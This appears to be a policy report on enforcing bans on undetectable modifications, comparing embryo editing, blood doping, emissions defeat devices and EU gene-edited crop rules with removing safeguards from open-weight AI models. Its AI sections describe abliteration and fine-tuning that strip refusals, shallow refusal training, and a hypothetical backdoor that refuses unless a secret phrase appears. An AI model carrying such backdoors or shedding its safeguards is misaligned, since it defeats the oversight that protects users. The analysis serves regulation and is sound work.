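# Enforcing bans on modifications that leave no detectable trace

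## Four bans on changes that are hard to detect

Some rules forbid a particular change to an object but leave the object itself legal. Enforcing them is routine when the change leaves a mark, as filing off a serial number does. It is much harder when an inspector can measure everything about the finished object and still not know whether anyone broke the rule. Regulators of human embryos, sport and vehicles have worked on this problem for years, with mixed results. A ban on removing the safeguards from downloadable AI models would face the same problem.

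Heritable (germline) editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to later generations. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did this in a case that became public in 2018. The editing tool cuts the DNA at a chosen spot, the cell repairs the cut, and the tool then breaks down, leaving only ordinary DNA. If the repaired stretch matches a variant that some people inherit anyway, even a perfect sequence of the child's genome cannot show where the variant came from.

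The World Anti-Doping Agency prohibits athletes from transfusing their own blood. An athlete has a bag of blood drawn some weeks before a race, waits for the body to replace it, and then has the stored red cells returned to carry more oxygen. Laboratories can detect blood from another person because a donor's cells differ from the athlete's. The athlete's own cells contain nothing foreign. Krumm, Botrè and colleagues (2022), in *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, note that laboratories can track these transfusions only through indirect markers.

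US law prohibits defeat devices, which are parts or software that weaken a vehicle's emission controls in normal driving. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the best-known example, diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and ran the full controls only during them. An inspector who followed the official procedure exactly would not detect the violation, even though the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

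The AI case concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. The proposed ban would forbid people to undo that training or to train dangerous abilities into the model. People can make these changes on their own hardware, and the altered weights look much like the originals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can centrally monitor these models, and that no reliable method exists to stop people using and sharing copies already in circulation.

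### Three things "no trace" can mean

Sometimes the altered thing is identical to a lawful one, as when an edited gene matches a natural variant. Better instruments don't help, because there is no difference to measure. A regulator has to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in laboratory notebooks, purchase orders, clinic records or accounts from colleagues.

In other cases the change is detectable only by comparison with a baseline, a record of the subject from before the change. One blood sample with a high haemoglobin reading proves little, because normal levels vary from person to person. The same reading means more if the athlete's last ten samples were all well below it. But someone must have taken those ten samples before there was any reason for suspicion.

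A change can also be easy to detect except during a test. The Volkswagen cars polluted on ordinary journeys, where any competent instrument could have measured the exhaust. More precise laboratory equipment would not have exposed the problem, because the cars ran clean during the tests.

Defeat devices belong almost entirely with changes that hide during tests. Blood doping is harder to classify. The reinfused cells are the athlete's own, so they are nearly identical to lawful blood and can be detected only by comparison with the athlete's baseline. They also seem identical partly because of the limits of today's instruments. Storage makes red cells less flexible and alters proteins on their surface, as Krumm and colleagues describe, and researchers hope to develop a test that detects this ageing.

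Gene editing also has a baseline in the parents' genomes. Comparing them with the child's would reveal a variant that neither parent carries. But every child is born with several dozen new mutations, so the comparison alone would not show which variants, if any, came from editing.

Safeguard removal can fall under all three descriptions, depending on what the inspector has. An inspector who has the original release can compare its weights with those of the altered model and see at once that something changed, which is a better baseline than any available in sport. An inspector who can only observe behaviour may be unable to tell the altered model from a lawful one, because some developers also publish models that never went through refusal training. A modifier could also create the equivalent of a defeat device by training a model to keep refusing unless the request contains a secret phrase.

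Many people who modify models do so openly. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and many are labeled as such. When a modified copy never leaves its owner's computer, the difficulty is more basic than any of those above, because an inspector might well be able to read the evidence but has no occasion to see it.

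### Detecting a feature and identifying an act

Detection means finding that a feature is present, while identification means showing that a banned act produced it, rather than nature or lawful activity. A tribunal needs identification, and offering it only detection causes many problems.

Altitude training increases red cell production, and hard exercise changes the volume of fluid in the blood. Krumm and colleagues compared published studies that had run blood and urine profiles through the official anti-doping software. Atypical profiles were more common where volunteers had taken prohibited substances, but they also appeared in studies of innocent causes. High exhaust readings on the road may also have an innocent cause, such as a broken catalyst. For AI models, Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour, so a company that adapted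 a model for customer service may have unintentionally weakened the model's refusals.

How strongly a test result can support an accusation depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of violators the test catches. Specificity is the share of non-violators it clears. The base rate is the share of the tested population that has broken the rule.

Take some invented figures. An agency tests 10,000 athletes, of whom 1% have doped, using a test with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It catches 80 of the 100 dopers. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 clean athletes, which is 99 people. So more than half of the 179 athletes under suspicion are innocent, on the strength of a test that sounds excellent. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $p$ and base rate $b$,

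$$P(\text{violator} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-p)(1-b)}.$$

In the example, this gives a 45% probability that an athlete who tests positive has doped. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 50%, whereas a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 89%. If 20% of the athletes had doped, the original test would already reach 95%. When offences are rare, most of the improvement comes from reducing false positives or from testing people whom other evidence already points to.

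Violators adapt, so a test may be less sensitive in the field than in studies of volunteers. Athletes already make blood tests less sensitive by taking very small, frequent doses. The regulator also doesn't know the base rate of violations, because they are hidden. If the test has 80% sensitivity, 179 flags in 10,000 imply a base rate of 1%. If cheats have reduced the sensitivity to 20%, the same 179 flags imply a base rate of about 4%.

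A test's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the question it is used to answer. Genome sequencing is extremely accurate at detecting whether a variant is present, but if it were used to test whether somebody had introduced the variant, it would also flag every natural carrier.

### Weights, refusals and skills

A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and there are typically billions of them. The long first stage of training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the predictions resemble real text. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in this stage.

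Later, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, either by giving it examples with a refusal as the right reply or by rewarding it for refusing. This changes the weights slightly further. The same weights store everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate part for the developer to seal. Developers can also ship a filter that screens requests and replies, but someone who has downloaded the model can choose not to run it. "Safeguard" here therefore means something built into the weights, chiefly refusal training.

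Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own paperwork. Someone else might fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, so that it refuses such requests less often. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that dozens of examples and minutes of fine-tuning are enough to defeat even current methods for making models resist such tampering.

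Direct editing requires no further training. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The technique is usually called abliteration. Safeguard removal means altering a model's weights, by either fine-tuning or direct editing, so that it complies with requests it used to refuse.

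None of this makes the model more skilled. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine what it shares. Tests by the AI company Anthropic on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, show that skill and willingness can differ. According to Stokel-Walker, the model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, a measure of its skill. In separate tests, which measured willingness, a copy without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

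Capability unlocking is fine-tuning that gives a model dangerous knowledge or skill it did not show before. Some researchers have successfully filtered texts on dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data. Abliterating such a model would stop it from refusing questions about those pathogens, but its answers would contain little useful information. Someone would have to train it on the missing material, which takes data and expertise that abliteration does not.

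Safeguard removal and capability unlocking are easier to distinguish by definition than by testing. A model that refuses every question about hacking scores zero on a hacking exam. If someone removes the refusals, the score jumps, though the model has learned nothing. An inspector comparing the two scores would mistake safeguard removal for capability unlocking, unless the baseline included a score for the original model with its refusals removed.

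### No general ban exists to enforce

A general ban on removing safeguards may not exist yet. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that no US federal policy even required developers to build specific safeguards into their models. The article was about Abliteration, a Californian start-up that offers a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The firm advertises this openly on its website, which promises AI that "doesn't say no", as Wright (2026) notes in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

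In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals before Congress that would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. These proposals would bind the companies that develop frontier models rather than ban modifications. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for banning open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. That is closer to a ban on modifications, but it would outlaw particular models, not the act of altering one.

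*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. A few minutes of fine-tuning would probably not qualify, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

Private rules leave similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the top 500 models carry permissive open-source licences, and the standard licences of that kind cannot restrict how people use the model. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. It is debatable whether a model with its refusals removed was "designed" for that, and the site has taken down at least one such model while leaving similar ones up. Ordinary criminal law still applies to what people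 later do with the model, such as breaking into a computer.

### The order of the work

Anyone drafting such a ban must first define the prohibited change, because inspectors cannot look for an undefined one. Regulators of gene-edited crops have argued at length about this definition. The next problem is detection. Sports regulators have the most experience with baselines, and vehicle regulators have the most experience with products that comply only during testing.

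When regulators can't detect a change, they can control access to the people and equipment that can make it. This is plausible for embryo editing, which needs a clinic, but much less so for modifications that vehicle owners make in a garage. For those, enforcers have pursued the suppliers of parts and software. The AI counterpart of a supplier might be a redistributor, who repackages and re-uploads a model that someone else has modified. Regulators can also act before a model is released by asking developers for tamper resistance, which is how well a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train or edit them away.

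Drafters leave penalties and measurement until last, though these determine whether the rest was worth doing. If fewer violators are caught, people may be obeying the rule or they may have become better at hiding, and enforcement figures alone cannot show which.

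## Defining the banned change: gene-edited crops and retrained models

The wording of a ban determines what an inspector will have to prove, as European lawmakers learned with gene-edited crops. From 2018, the EU's rules for a plant depended on how the breeder had made it, and for some plants no laboratory could determine that. In 2026, lawmakers adopted a replacement that relies much more on limits on the plant itself.

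### Four ways to write a ban

A ban can define the forbidden change by the process that produced it. It might forbid the sale of any plant that a breeder has gene-edited, even one identical to a wild plant. Bans on human embryo editing also work this way. To enforce such a ban, an inspector has to find out what happened in a laboratory, perhaps years earlier.

A ban can instead limit the result, as car exhaust limits do. An inspector then needs only a sample and an instrument. But drivers break the limit whether they cheated or their engines developed a fault.

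A ban defined by purpose applies only to people who were trying to bring about the change, not to those who cause it by accident. The main evidence is therefore messages, advertisements and internal plans, so people who keep quiet about their aims are hard to convict.

Lawmakers can also forbid the supply of tools or services for making the change, instead of the change itself. Suppliers advertise and take payments, so they are easier to find than their customers. Such a ban does not cover anyone who can make the tool at home, and it is awkward to draft when the tool also has lawful uses.

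### The 2018 ruling: a ban by process

The EU's main directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), from 2001, requires developers to get authorisation before they release or sell a GMO. It exempts plants produced by older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds or pollen to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants.

Gene editing, which often leaves no foreign DNA behind, mostly developed after 2001. In July 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the exemption for mutagenesis did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since that year.

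A breeder needs no GMO authorisation to sell a plant if irradiating the seed changed one DNA letter, but does need one if gene editing made the same change, even though the two plants may be identical.

EU law also requires applicants to supply a test that recognises their plant and no other. This worked well for older GMOs, whose makers had inserted foreign DNA, often thousands of letters long, at a random point. The sequence where the insert meets the plant's own DNA almost certainly exists nowhere else, and the plant's descendants inherit it. Laboratories had validated tests for 89 such insertions by 2023. They could also catch some undeclared GMOs by screening shipments for pieces of foreign DNA that many GMOs share.

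### Why a DNA match "may not be court-proof"

A small edit creates no such junction, so the test has to look for one or a few changed DNA letters. The European Network of GMO Laboratories warned in *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (2023) that if the altered sequence is not unique, any conclusion about its source "may not be court-proof".

The argument starts from how often plants mutate. In thale cress, a common laboratory plant, any given DNA letter has about a seven in a billion chance of changing in each generation, which produces about 175 new single-letter variants in every 100 plants. If a crop mutated at the same rate, a billion plants with two copies of each chromosome would together carry about 14 new mutations at any given letter. Breeders who use radiation or chemicals raise the rate by several orders of magnitude, and their plants are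 exempt.

No one has a full list of the genetic variants that already exist. Sequence databases are growing quickly, but they don't cover every variety, let alone every plant, so a variant with no match in them may still exist unrecorded.

Even a complete list would go out of date. A conventional breeder could produce the same change next year, and a test that identifies only one company's edited plant today would then also flag the conventionally bred plant. A defendant can raise this possibility in court, and the prosecutor cannot rule it out from the DNA alone.

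Some edited plants can still be detected, according to the network. Long insertions and deletions often create a new junction that laboratories can test for in the usual way. In a pure batch of seed, laboratories might identify an edited variety by testing for the edit together with the variety's other genetic markers. Short edits in mixed shipments are much harder to detect, and undisclosed edits are harder still because the laboratory doesn't know where to look. Without a shared marker to screen for, a laboratory would have to run a separate test for every known edit in a species, which could soon mean hundreds of tests.

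### The canola dispute

*A Real-Time Quantitative PCR Method Specific for Detection and Quantification* (Chhalliyil, Ilves and colleagues, September 2020) describes a test for a canola (a type of oilseed rape) that the company Cibus sold in North America. Greenpeace and VLOG, a German association that licenses a "without genetic engineering" food label, helped fund the work.

A change of one DNA letter, from G to T, in the gene AHAS1C helps this canola survive certain weedkillers. A competing type, Clearfield, has the same change in a closely related gene, AHAS3A, produced by chemical mutagenesis. The test therefore had to detect the mutation and identify which gene it was in. It uses PCR, a method that copies a stretch of DNA repeatedly if two short strands, called primers, match its ends. One primer matches a letter that distinguishes AHAS1C from AHAS3A, and the other matches the mutation.

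Only three of 93 runs on ordinary and Clearfield canola gave any signal, and those took 41 or more rounds of copying. The same amount of Cibus DNA gave a signal after about 25 rounds. Chhalliyil and colleagues concluded that the test met all the EU's legal requirements and that regulators could treat edited crops like other GMOs.

Germany's food safety regulator, the BVL, disagreed two days later. In *Novel detection method makes promises towards the specific detection* (2020), it accepted that the test found the mutation but not that it could show where the mutation came from. Cibus had told the Canadian authorities that the canola's mutation arose spontaneously while plant cells were growing in tissue culture, during an editing project but not because of the editing. The BVL also had experimental canola lines with an identical mutation, some edited and some not. In preliminary work, ordinary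 PCR detected the mutation in these lines but could not tell the two groups apart.

In *Detection Method for Cibus SU Canola* (2020), VLOG's law firm, GGSC, made a better argument than the test's makers did. It argued that a test need only recognise the plant, because patents, scientific papers and Canadian regulatory files could prove how Cibus had made it. EU law already lets inspectors examine such documents. A positive test would also justify suspicion, which is enough for the authorities to investigate and hold a shipment.

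The European Commission (2020) replied that the test could not separate regulated products from unregulated ones, but accepted that national authorities could use it alongside other controls. This seems right for a product with a public file, but it does not help much with a developer who has disclosed nothing, or with grain from hundreds of farms.

GGSC and BVL also disagreed about what the law prohibited. GGSC considered the canola a GMO because its developer had used an editing technique, whether or not that technique produced the mutation. BVL assumed that a mutation from tissue culture fell outside the GMO rules. A better test could not have settled this disagreement. Anyone who bans a process has to decide whether the ban covers any use of the process or only changes that result from it.

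The European Network of GMO Laboratories reported in 2023 that, in follow-up experiments, the test could also react to canola without the mutation, and judged it unfit for official use. Better chemistry might fix that failure of detection. *An Editing-Site-Specific PCR Method for Detection and Quantification of CAO1-Edited Rice* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a test that recognises one known edited rice by its unusual sequence. The critics were therefore right that laboratories can build tests for at least some known edits, but these tests cannot show the origin of a sequence that could have arisen in several ways.

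### The 2026 regulation: limits on the plant

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Lawmakers adopted it partly because enforcement was difficult. They also thought the old authorisation procedure was out of proportion to the risks of some edited plants, and they wanted crops that cope better with disease and a changing climate.

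The regulation covers plants made by changing DNA at chosen spots or by inserting DNA from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. Plants containing DNA from any other source stay under the ordinary GMO rules.

Category 1 covers plants that lawmakers regard as equivalent to conventional ones. Each edit may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. No protein-coding sequence may have more than three such edits, not counting those in its non-coding or regulatory parts. Developers may also insert longer stretches of DNA that already exist in plants that can be crossed with the crop, generally only if they do not interrupt one of the crop's own genes. A plant may have at most 20 changes in total per set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, could have 120.

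Any other edited plant is in category 2 and remains under GMO law, with some adjustments, as does any plant intended to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. An edited version of the disputed canola would be in category 2 because of its purpose, even though its one changed DNA letter is well within the size limit. Lawmakers kept this restriction because they were worried about resistant weeds and heavier spraying, even though a laboratory may be unable to prove a violation from DNA alone. Applicants must still provide a detection method for category 2 plants, but regulators can relax the requirements if identification isn't feasible.

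A developer who wants category 1 status has to apply for it:

1. Before a field trial, the developer sends a national authority the relevant DNA sequences, an account of the techniques used and evidence that the plant meets the limits. The developer must also declare that the plant has no excluded trait among its intended ones, and provide evidence linking the edits to those traits.
2. The authority has 30 working days to write a report. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object.
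3. If nobody objects, the authority decides within 10 working days. Otherwise the Commission decides, after consulting the European Food Safety Authority.

A developer who goes straight to market applies to the European Food Safety Authority, and the Commission decides. Offspring from conventional crosses keep the status, but a further edit requires a new application.

This procedure shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who shows what the plant is, so an inspector does not have to work out how it was made. Breeders have a reason to cooperate because category 1 status frees them from the GMO rules. But a breeder who edits a plant and sells it as conventional still breaks the law, and a laboratory is no more likely to catch that breeder than it was in 2018.

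According to the European Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and the old GMO rules remain in force until then. Officials still have to specify what information shows that a plant is edited. The Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules that decision for early 2028.

Critics could call the limits arbitrary. An insertion of 21 letters is not obviously more dangerous than one of 20, and changing a single letter can matter more than a long deletion. They could also object that each of 120 changes could occur naturally while that particular combination almost certainly would not. Lawmakers replied that they had based the limits on the kinds and numbers of changes seen in nature and in conventional breeding. Those numbers can be large. The European Network of GMO Laboratories cites a comparison of two maize lines in which each had more than 3,000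 insertions and deletions that the other lacked. But nobody had selected all those differences for their effects, so the comparison only partly answers the objection about combinations. The better defence is that officials can check a number, and the Commission can revise it when the evidence changes. However, the limits measure resemblance to conventional plants, and checking them does not assess risk.

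### Keeping category 1 plants out of organic farming

Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, at least until lawmakers have further considered whether gene editing fits organic principles. Because these plants could have arisen conventionally, testing a crop will often fail to show that a farmer broke the rule.

Enforcement has to begin with the seed. Each approved plant gets an identification number and a public database entry summarizing the techniques that produced it. Anyone who supplies its seed or other planting material, even for free, must label it "NGT-1" and give the number. Official catalogues of plant varieties must carry the same information. An inspector on an organic farm can compare seed labels and invoices with the crop in the field, then look up the variety.

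The records become less direct further along the supply chain. The NGT-1 label is for planting material, so a bag of flour from category 1 wheat does not have to carry it. A baker of organic bread depends on paperwork tracing the flour back through the mill to the farm. Developers can also ask the authorities to keep DNA sequences confidential, which could leave a private certifier unable to test even for a declared edit.

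Accidental or technically unavoidable traces do not breach the organic rules. This is fair to a farmer when pollen blows in from a neighbour's field, but even a perfect test for editing could not prove a breach by itself, because the inspector would also need evidence of how the material got there.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A model's safeguards can weaken without anyone intending it, much as a crop's genes can mutate spontaneously. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on widely used collections of everyday instructions that nobody had designed to weaken safeguards. After training on one such collection, a Llama 2 model's rate of harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 16%. Deliberate attacks raised the rate much more, sometimes with only ten examples.

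Qi and colleagues suggested a likely mechanism in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They found that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. If a model begins with an apology, it usually goes on to refuse, but if something pushes it past that opening, it often continues with the harmful answer. Because the training's effect is concentrated in those first words, fine-tuning on thousands of examples that begin by helping could easily disrupt it.

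The side effects can also go beyond refusals. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user sometimes gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The training data was not benign, but a reader would not have predicted this advice from it.

An inspector who measures a fall in a model's refusals therefore has much the same problem as a laboratory that finds the canola mutation. Both have found a real change that may have an innocent cause.

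### Testing the definitions on three models

In one hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on medical questions and finds that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests. In a second, someone deliberately removes the same model's refusals. In a third, someone trains it on technical documents about biological weapons but leaves its refusal training alone.

| Definition | Medical fine-tune | Deliberate removal | Weapons training |
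|---|---|---|---|
| Process: listed techniques or data | Allowed, unless the list covers ordinary fine-tuning | Banned if the technique is on the list | Banned if the data are on the list |
| Result: limit on harmful answers | Banned if the loss exceeds the limit | Banned | Missed if the model still refuses |
| Purpose: intent to weaken safeguards or add dangerous skill | Allowed | Banned, if intent can be proved | Banned, if intent can be proved |
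| Tool or service: supplying the means | Allowed | Reaches a supplier, but not someone working alone | Reaches a supplier of the data, but not someone who collected it |

A list of banned processes would go out of date quickly. A court had to rule on how the EU's 2001 directive applied to techniques that mostly developed after its adoption, and methods of altering models change faster than those of plant breeding. A list of banned training data would also have gaps. One of the attacks in Qi's 2023 study used ten examples with no openly harmful content, which taught the model to regard itself as completely obedient. Violations would also be hard to prove, because weights contain no readable record of the training examples. An inspector would need training logs, which a person working at home can delete.

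A limit on results is easier to check, but someone has to choose the number. Suppose the original model answers 2% of a set of harmful requests, the medical version 15% and the stripped version 95%. The medical company would break a 10% limit. A 50% limit would clear it, but would also clear anyone who removed refusals until the model answered 49% of the requests. The drafter must also decide whether the limit applies only to modified models. If it does, a developer could lawfully publish a model that never had refusal training and behaves just like the banned one.

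The weapons case needs a separate limit on the model's skill. The modified model might refuse every test question and still contain the new knowledge, so testers would have to remove the refusal behavior from both the original and modified versions before comparing them.

Purpose is a better way than any measurement to tell the medical company from someone who set out to remove a model's refusals. The distinction is less clear if the company weakened the refusals on purpose because the model would not discuss overdoses with doctors. Safety researchers also remove refusals to find out what a model can do, and a vaccine laboratory may train a model on some of the same papers as a weapons maker, so the law would have to state which purposes it allows. Many uploaders now label their models as uncensored, which makes intent easy to prove, but they would probably stop once the label became evidence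 against them.

A ban on tools or services could reach a business like Abliteration, the start-up that sells access to a model without many of its usual safeguards. It could not cover general fine-tuning software, because the medical company uses that too. The ban would have to define products by their main function or by how the seller markets them, and it would miss anyone who wrote their own code.

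The most workable wording would probably use the results of retraining to decide which models to investigate, and purpose or knowledge to decide who is guilty. If refusals fell sharply, the publisher would have to produce training records and explain the change. The medical company could show its data and repair the model. If it had measured the fall in refusals and published the model anyway, it could not call the fall an accident. Dangerous skills would need a separate limit, regardless of any change in refusals.

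European regulators can ask crop breeders for this kind of explanation because breeders need permission to sell seed. Someone who uploads a model anonymously needs no permission and has no reason to supply records, so the same wording would be much easier to enforce against companies than against that person.

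## Comparing each athlete with their own past: the biological passport

Before 2009, sports officials judged the blood of all athletes of the same sex by the same limits. The limits for haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, were 175 grams per litre for men and 150 for women (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024, *Athlete biological passport*). A man with a natural level of 145 could raise it by a fifth without exceeding the limit. Common limits also put innocent people under suspicion. The men's limit for haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, was 50%, but about one in ten elite male rowers naturally has more than 51%.

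The athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced in 2009, gives each athlete personal limits instead. Officials sample the athlete's blood for years and check whether each new result fits the earlier ones. They look for the effects of doping on the body, so they don't need to find a drug.

In 2014, WADA added a steroid section to the passport, based on urine samples. Laboratories had treated a ratio of testosterone to a related hormone, epitestosterone, as suspicious if it was above 4. A common gene deletion lowers this ratio. In one study that Dragčević and colleagues cite, 80% of Asian athletes had the deletion, against about 7% of white athletes. Someone with the deletion could take testosterone and stay below 4, but would be more likely to exceed a limit based on their own past samples.

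### Haemoglobin, young cells and the OFF-score

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Doctors give a synthetic version to patients with anaemia, and endurance athletes have misused it since the 1990s. Newly made red cells, called reticulocytes, circulate for a short time before they mature, so the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes indicates how fast the marrow is producing them.

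Haemoglobin and reticulocytes both tend to rise while an athlete is taking EPO. When the athlete stops, the extra red cells remain for weeks, and the body reacts to the surplus by making fewer new ones. High haemoglobin with few reticulocytes is therefore a sign of recent doping. Reinfusing stored blood has a similar effect, because it also creates a surplus.

The OFF-score combines the two measurements. Krumm and Faiss (2021), in *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, give the formula as

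$$\text{OFF-score} = \text{haemoglobin (g/L)} - 60\sqrt{\text{reticulocyte percentage}}.$$

An athlete with haemoglobin of 150 and 1.0% reticulocytes scores 150 − 60 = 90. If haemoglobin rises to 165 and reticulocytes fall to 0.4%, the score rises to about 127. That is a 41% increase in the score, compared with only 10% in haemoglobin.

Drawing blood for later use changes the score in the other direction. In one study that Krumm and Faiss reviewed, volunteers gave a bag of blood and later received it back. After the donation, their reticulocytes rose by 57% and their OFF-scores fell by 25%. After the reinfusion, reticulocytes fell by 23% and OFF-scores rose by 10%. The donation changed both measures more than the reinfusion did, even though the reinfusion is what benefits the athlete.

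### How personal limits narrow

WADA's software starts with what is normal for similar athletes and gives more weight to the athlete's own results as they accumulate. The official model allows for sex, age, type of sport and altitude, among other things. A much simpler model with invented figures illustrates the principle.

Suppose that haemoglobin averages $\mu = 150$ across a population, that athletes' personal averages vary around this with a standard deviation of $\tau = 10$, and that one athlete's readings vary around their personal average with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$. All these variations follow the normal distribution. After $n$ samples averaging $\bar{x}$, the best estimate of the athlete's personal average is

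$$m = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + n\bar{x}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2},$$

and 99% of the athlete's next readings should lie within

$$m \pm 2.58\sqrt{\frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2} + \sigma^2}.$$

The first term under the square root is the remaining uncertainty about the athlete's average, which shrinks with every sample. The second is ordinary variation from one reading to the next, which no amount of testing removes. For an athlete whose samples average 145, the limits are:

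| Earlier samples | Lower limit (g/L) | Upper limit (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 179 |
| 1 | 129 | 163 |
| 5 | 131 | 159 |
| Unlimited | 132 | 158 |

A reading of 165 would look normal in an athlete's first sample but atypical in the sixth, because the range expected for that athlete narrows as samples accumulate. Most of the narrowing comes from the first sample, and samples after the fifth add little.

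The limits can be set too high if the athlete was already doping when the first samples were taken. If the first five samples averaged 155 for that reason, the upper limit would be 169. An athlete could also increase doping gradually, so that each new reading shifts the limits slightly. *Angiogenic Doping* (Lehto, Sima and colleagues, 2026) calls slow change a potential "Achilles heel" of the passport, because several years of it could resemble the results of hard training.

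Limits set at 99% will flag some clean athletes. One reading in a hundred falls outside them by chance, so a clean athlete who gives ten samples has about a 10% chance of at least one atypical haemoglobin reading. This is one reason WADA does not treat a flag as proof.

### From sample to charge

Heat and delay can damage blood, so trained collectors keep it cool, and laboratories use the temperature and journey time to calculate whether it is still usable. Laboratories also use the same model of analyser. These rules are partly a response to early disputes, when athletes blamed differences in procedure for their results and officials had to discard 5–8% of the contested samples, according to Dragčević and colleagues.

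The software reports an atypical passport finding if haemoglobin or the OFF-score is outside the athlete's limits, or if the whole sequence varies more than it should. One expert then reviews the profile. If that expert's opinion is "likely doping", two more join the review, and the case continues only if all three agree. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals in doping cases, quotes these review steps in *World Athletics (WA) v. Norah Jeruto*.

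Officials then compile a file of evidence and, if the case still stands, report an adverse passport finding. The athlete can offer an explanation. If it does not persuade the experts, the sport's governing body can bring a charge, which a tribunal decides.

Human judgement is necessary because haemoglobin is measured as a concentration. It falls when plasma, the watery part of the blood, expands, even if the athlete has lost no red cells. Hard endurance exercise often causes this expansion. In one study of professional cyclists that Krumm and Faiss reviewed, haemoglobin had dropped by 12% by the 19th day of the Tour de France. An expert who knew the date of the sample would expect the fall, and might be more suspicious of a rider whose haemoglobin had stayed level.

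Altitude can produce a pattern that looks like doping. Dragčević and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which haemoglobin rose by up to about 9 g/L at altitude and took two weeks to return to normal at sea level. Reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells, fall after descent. For some days, an athlete home from a mountain training camp may therefore have high haemoglobin and few reticulocytes, much like someone who has just stopped taking EPO. Experts can check the athlete's travel records and compare explanations with published research. For example, female athletes often attribute a drop in haemoglobin to heavy periods, but studies have found that the menstrual cycle has little effect on the blood profile.

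### Trials of the passport

Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019) ran the most careful test of how well the passport works, a randomised trial reported in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*. They gave 48 trained cyclists either EPO or a placebo. One rider dropped out, leaving 47 complete passports, 23 from the EPO group and 24 from the placebo group. Two specialists from an anti-doping laboratory, who did not know which riders had received EPO, independently classified each passport as negative, suspicious or positive.

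Both specialists flagged 21 of the 23 doped riders, a sensitivity of 91.3%. One flagged none of the 24 placebo riders and the other flagged one, so their specificities were 100% and 95.8%. Two urine tests for EPO had sensitivities of 63.8% and 58.6%. They worked well for only a few days after a dose, but the extra red cells lasted much longer.

The comparison makes the passport look somewhat better than it is. The urine figures are for single samples, while the specialists judged each rider on a series of seven blood samples. The 91.3% also counts "suspicious" passports as detections. The specialists classified only 14 and 15 riders as positive outright, or 61% and 65% of those who had taken EPO.

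The trial covered only the first stage of the official process. Heuberger and colleagues did not have access to WADA's software, so they built an imitation, and the WADA experts they invited to review the profiles declined. The expert panel sees only profiles that someone has already flagged, so it could have dismissed some false or true accusations, but it could not have found the two riders whom each specialist missed.

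Other studies have found much lower sensitivity. In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) gave small doses of EPO to ten volunteers. The total amount of haemoglobin in their bodies rose by 10%, about as much as if they had reinfused two bags of blood, but the passport software did not flag any of them while they were receiving the drug.

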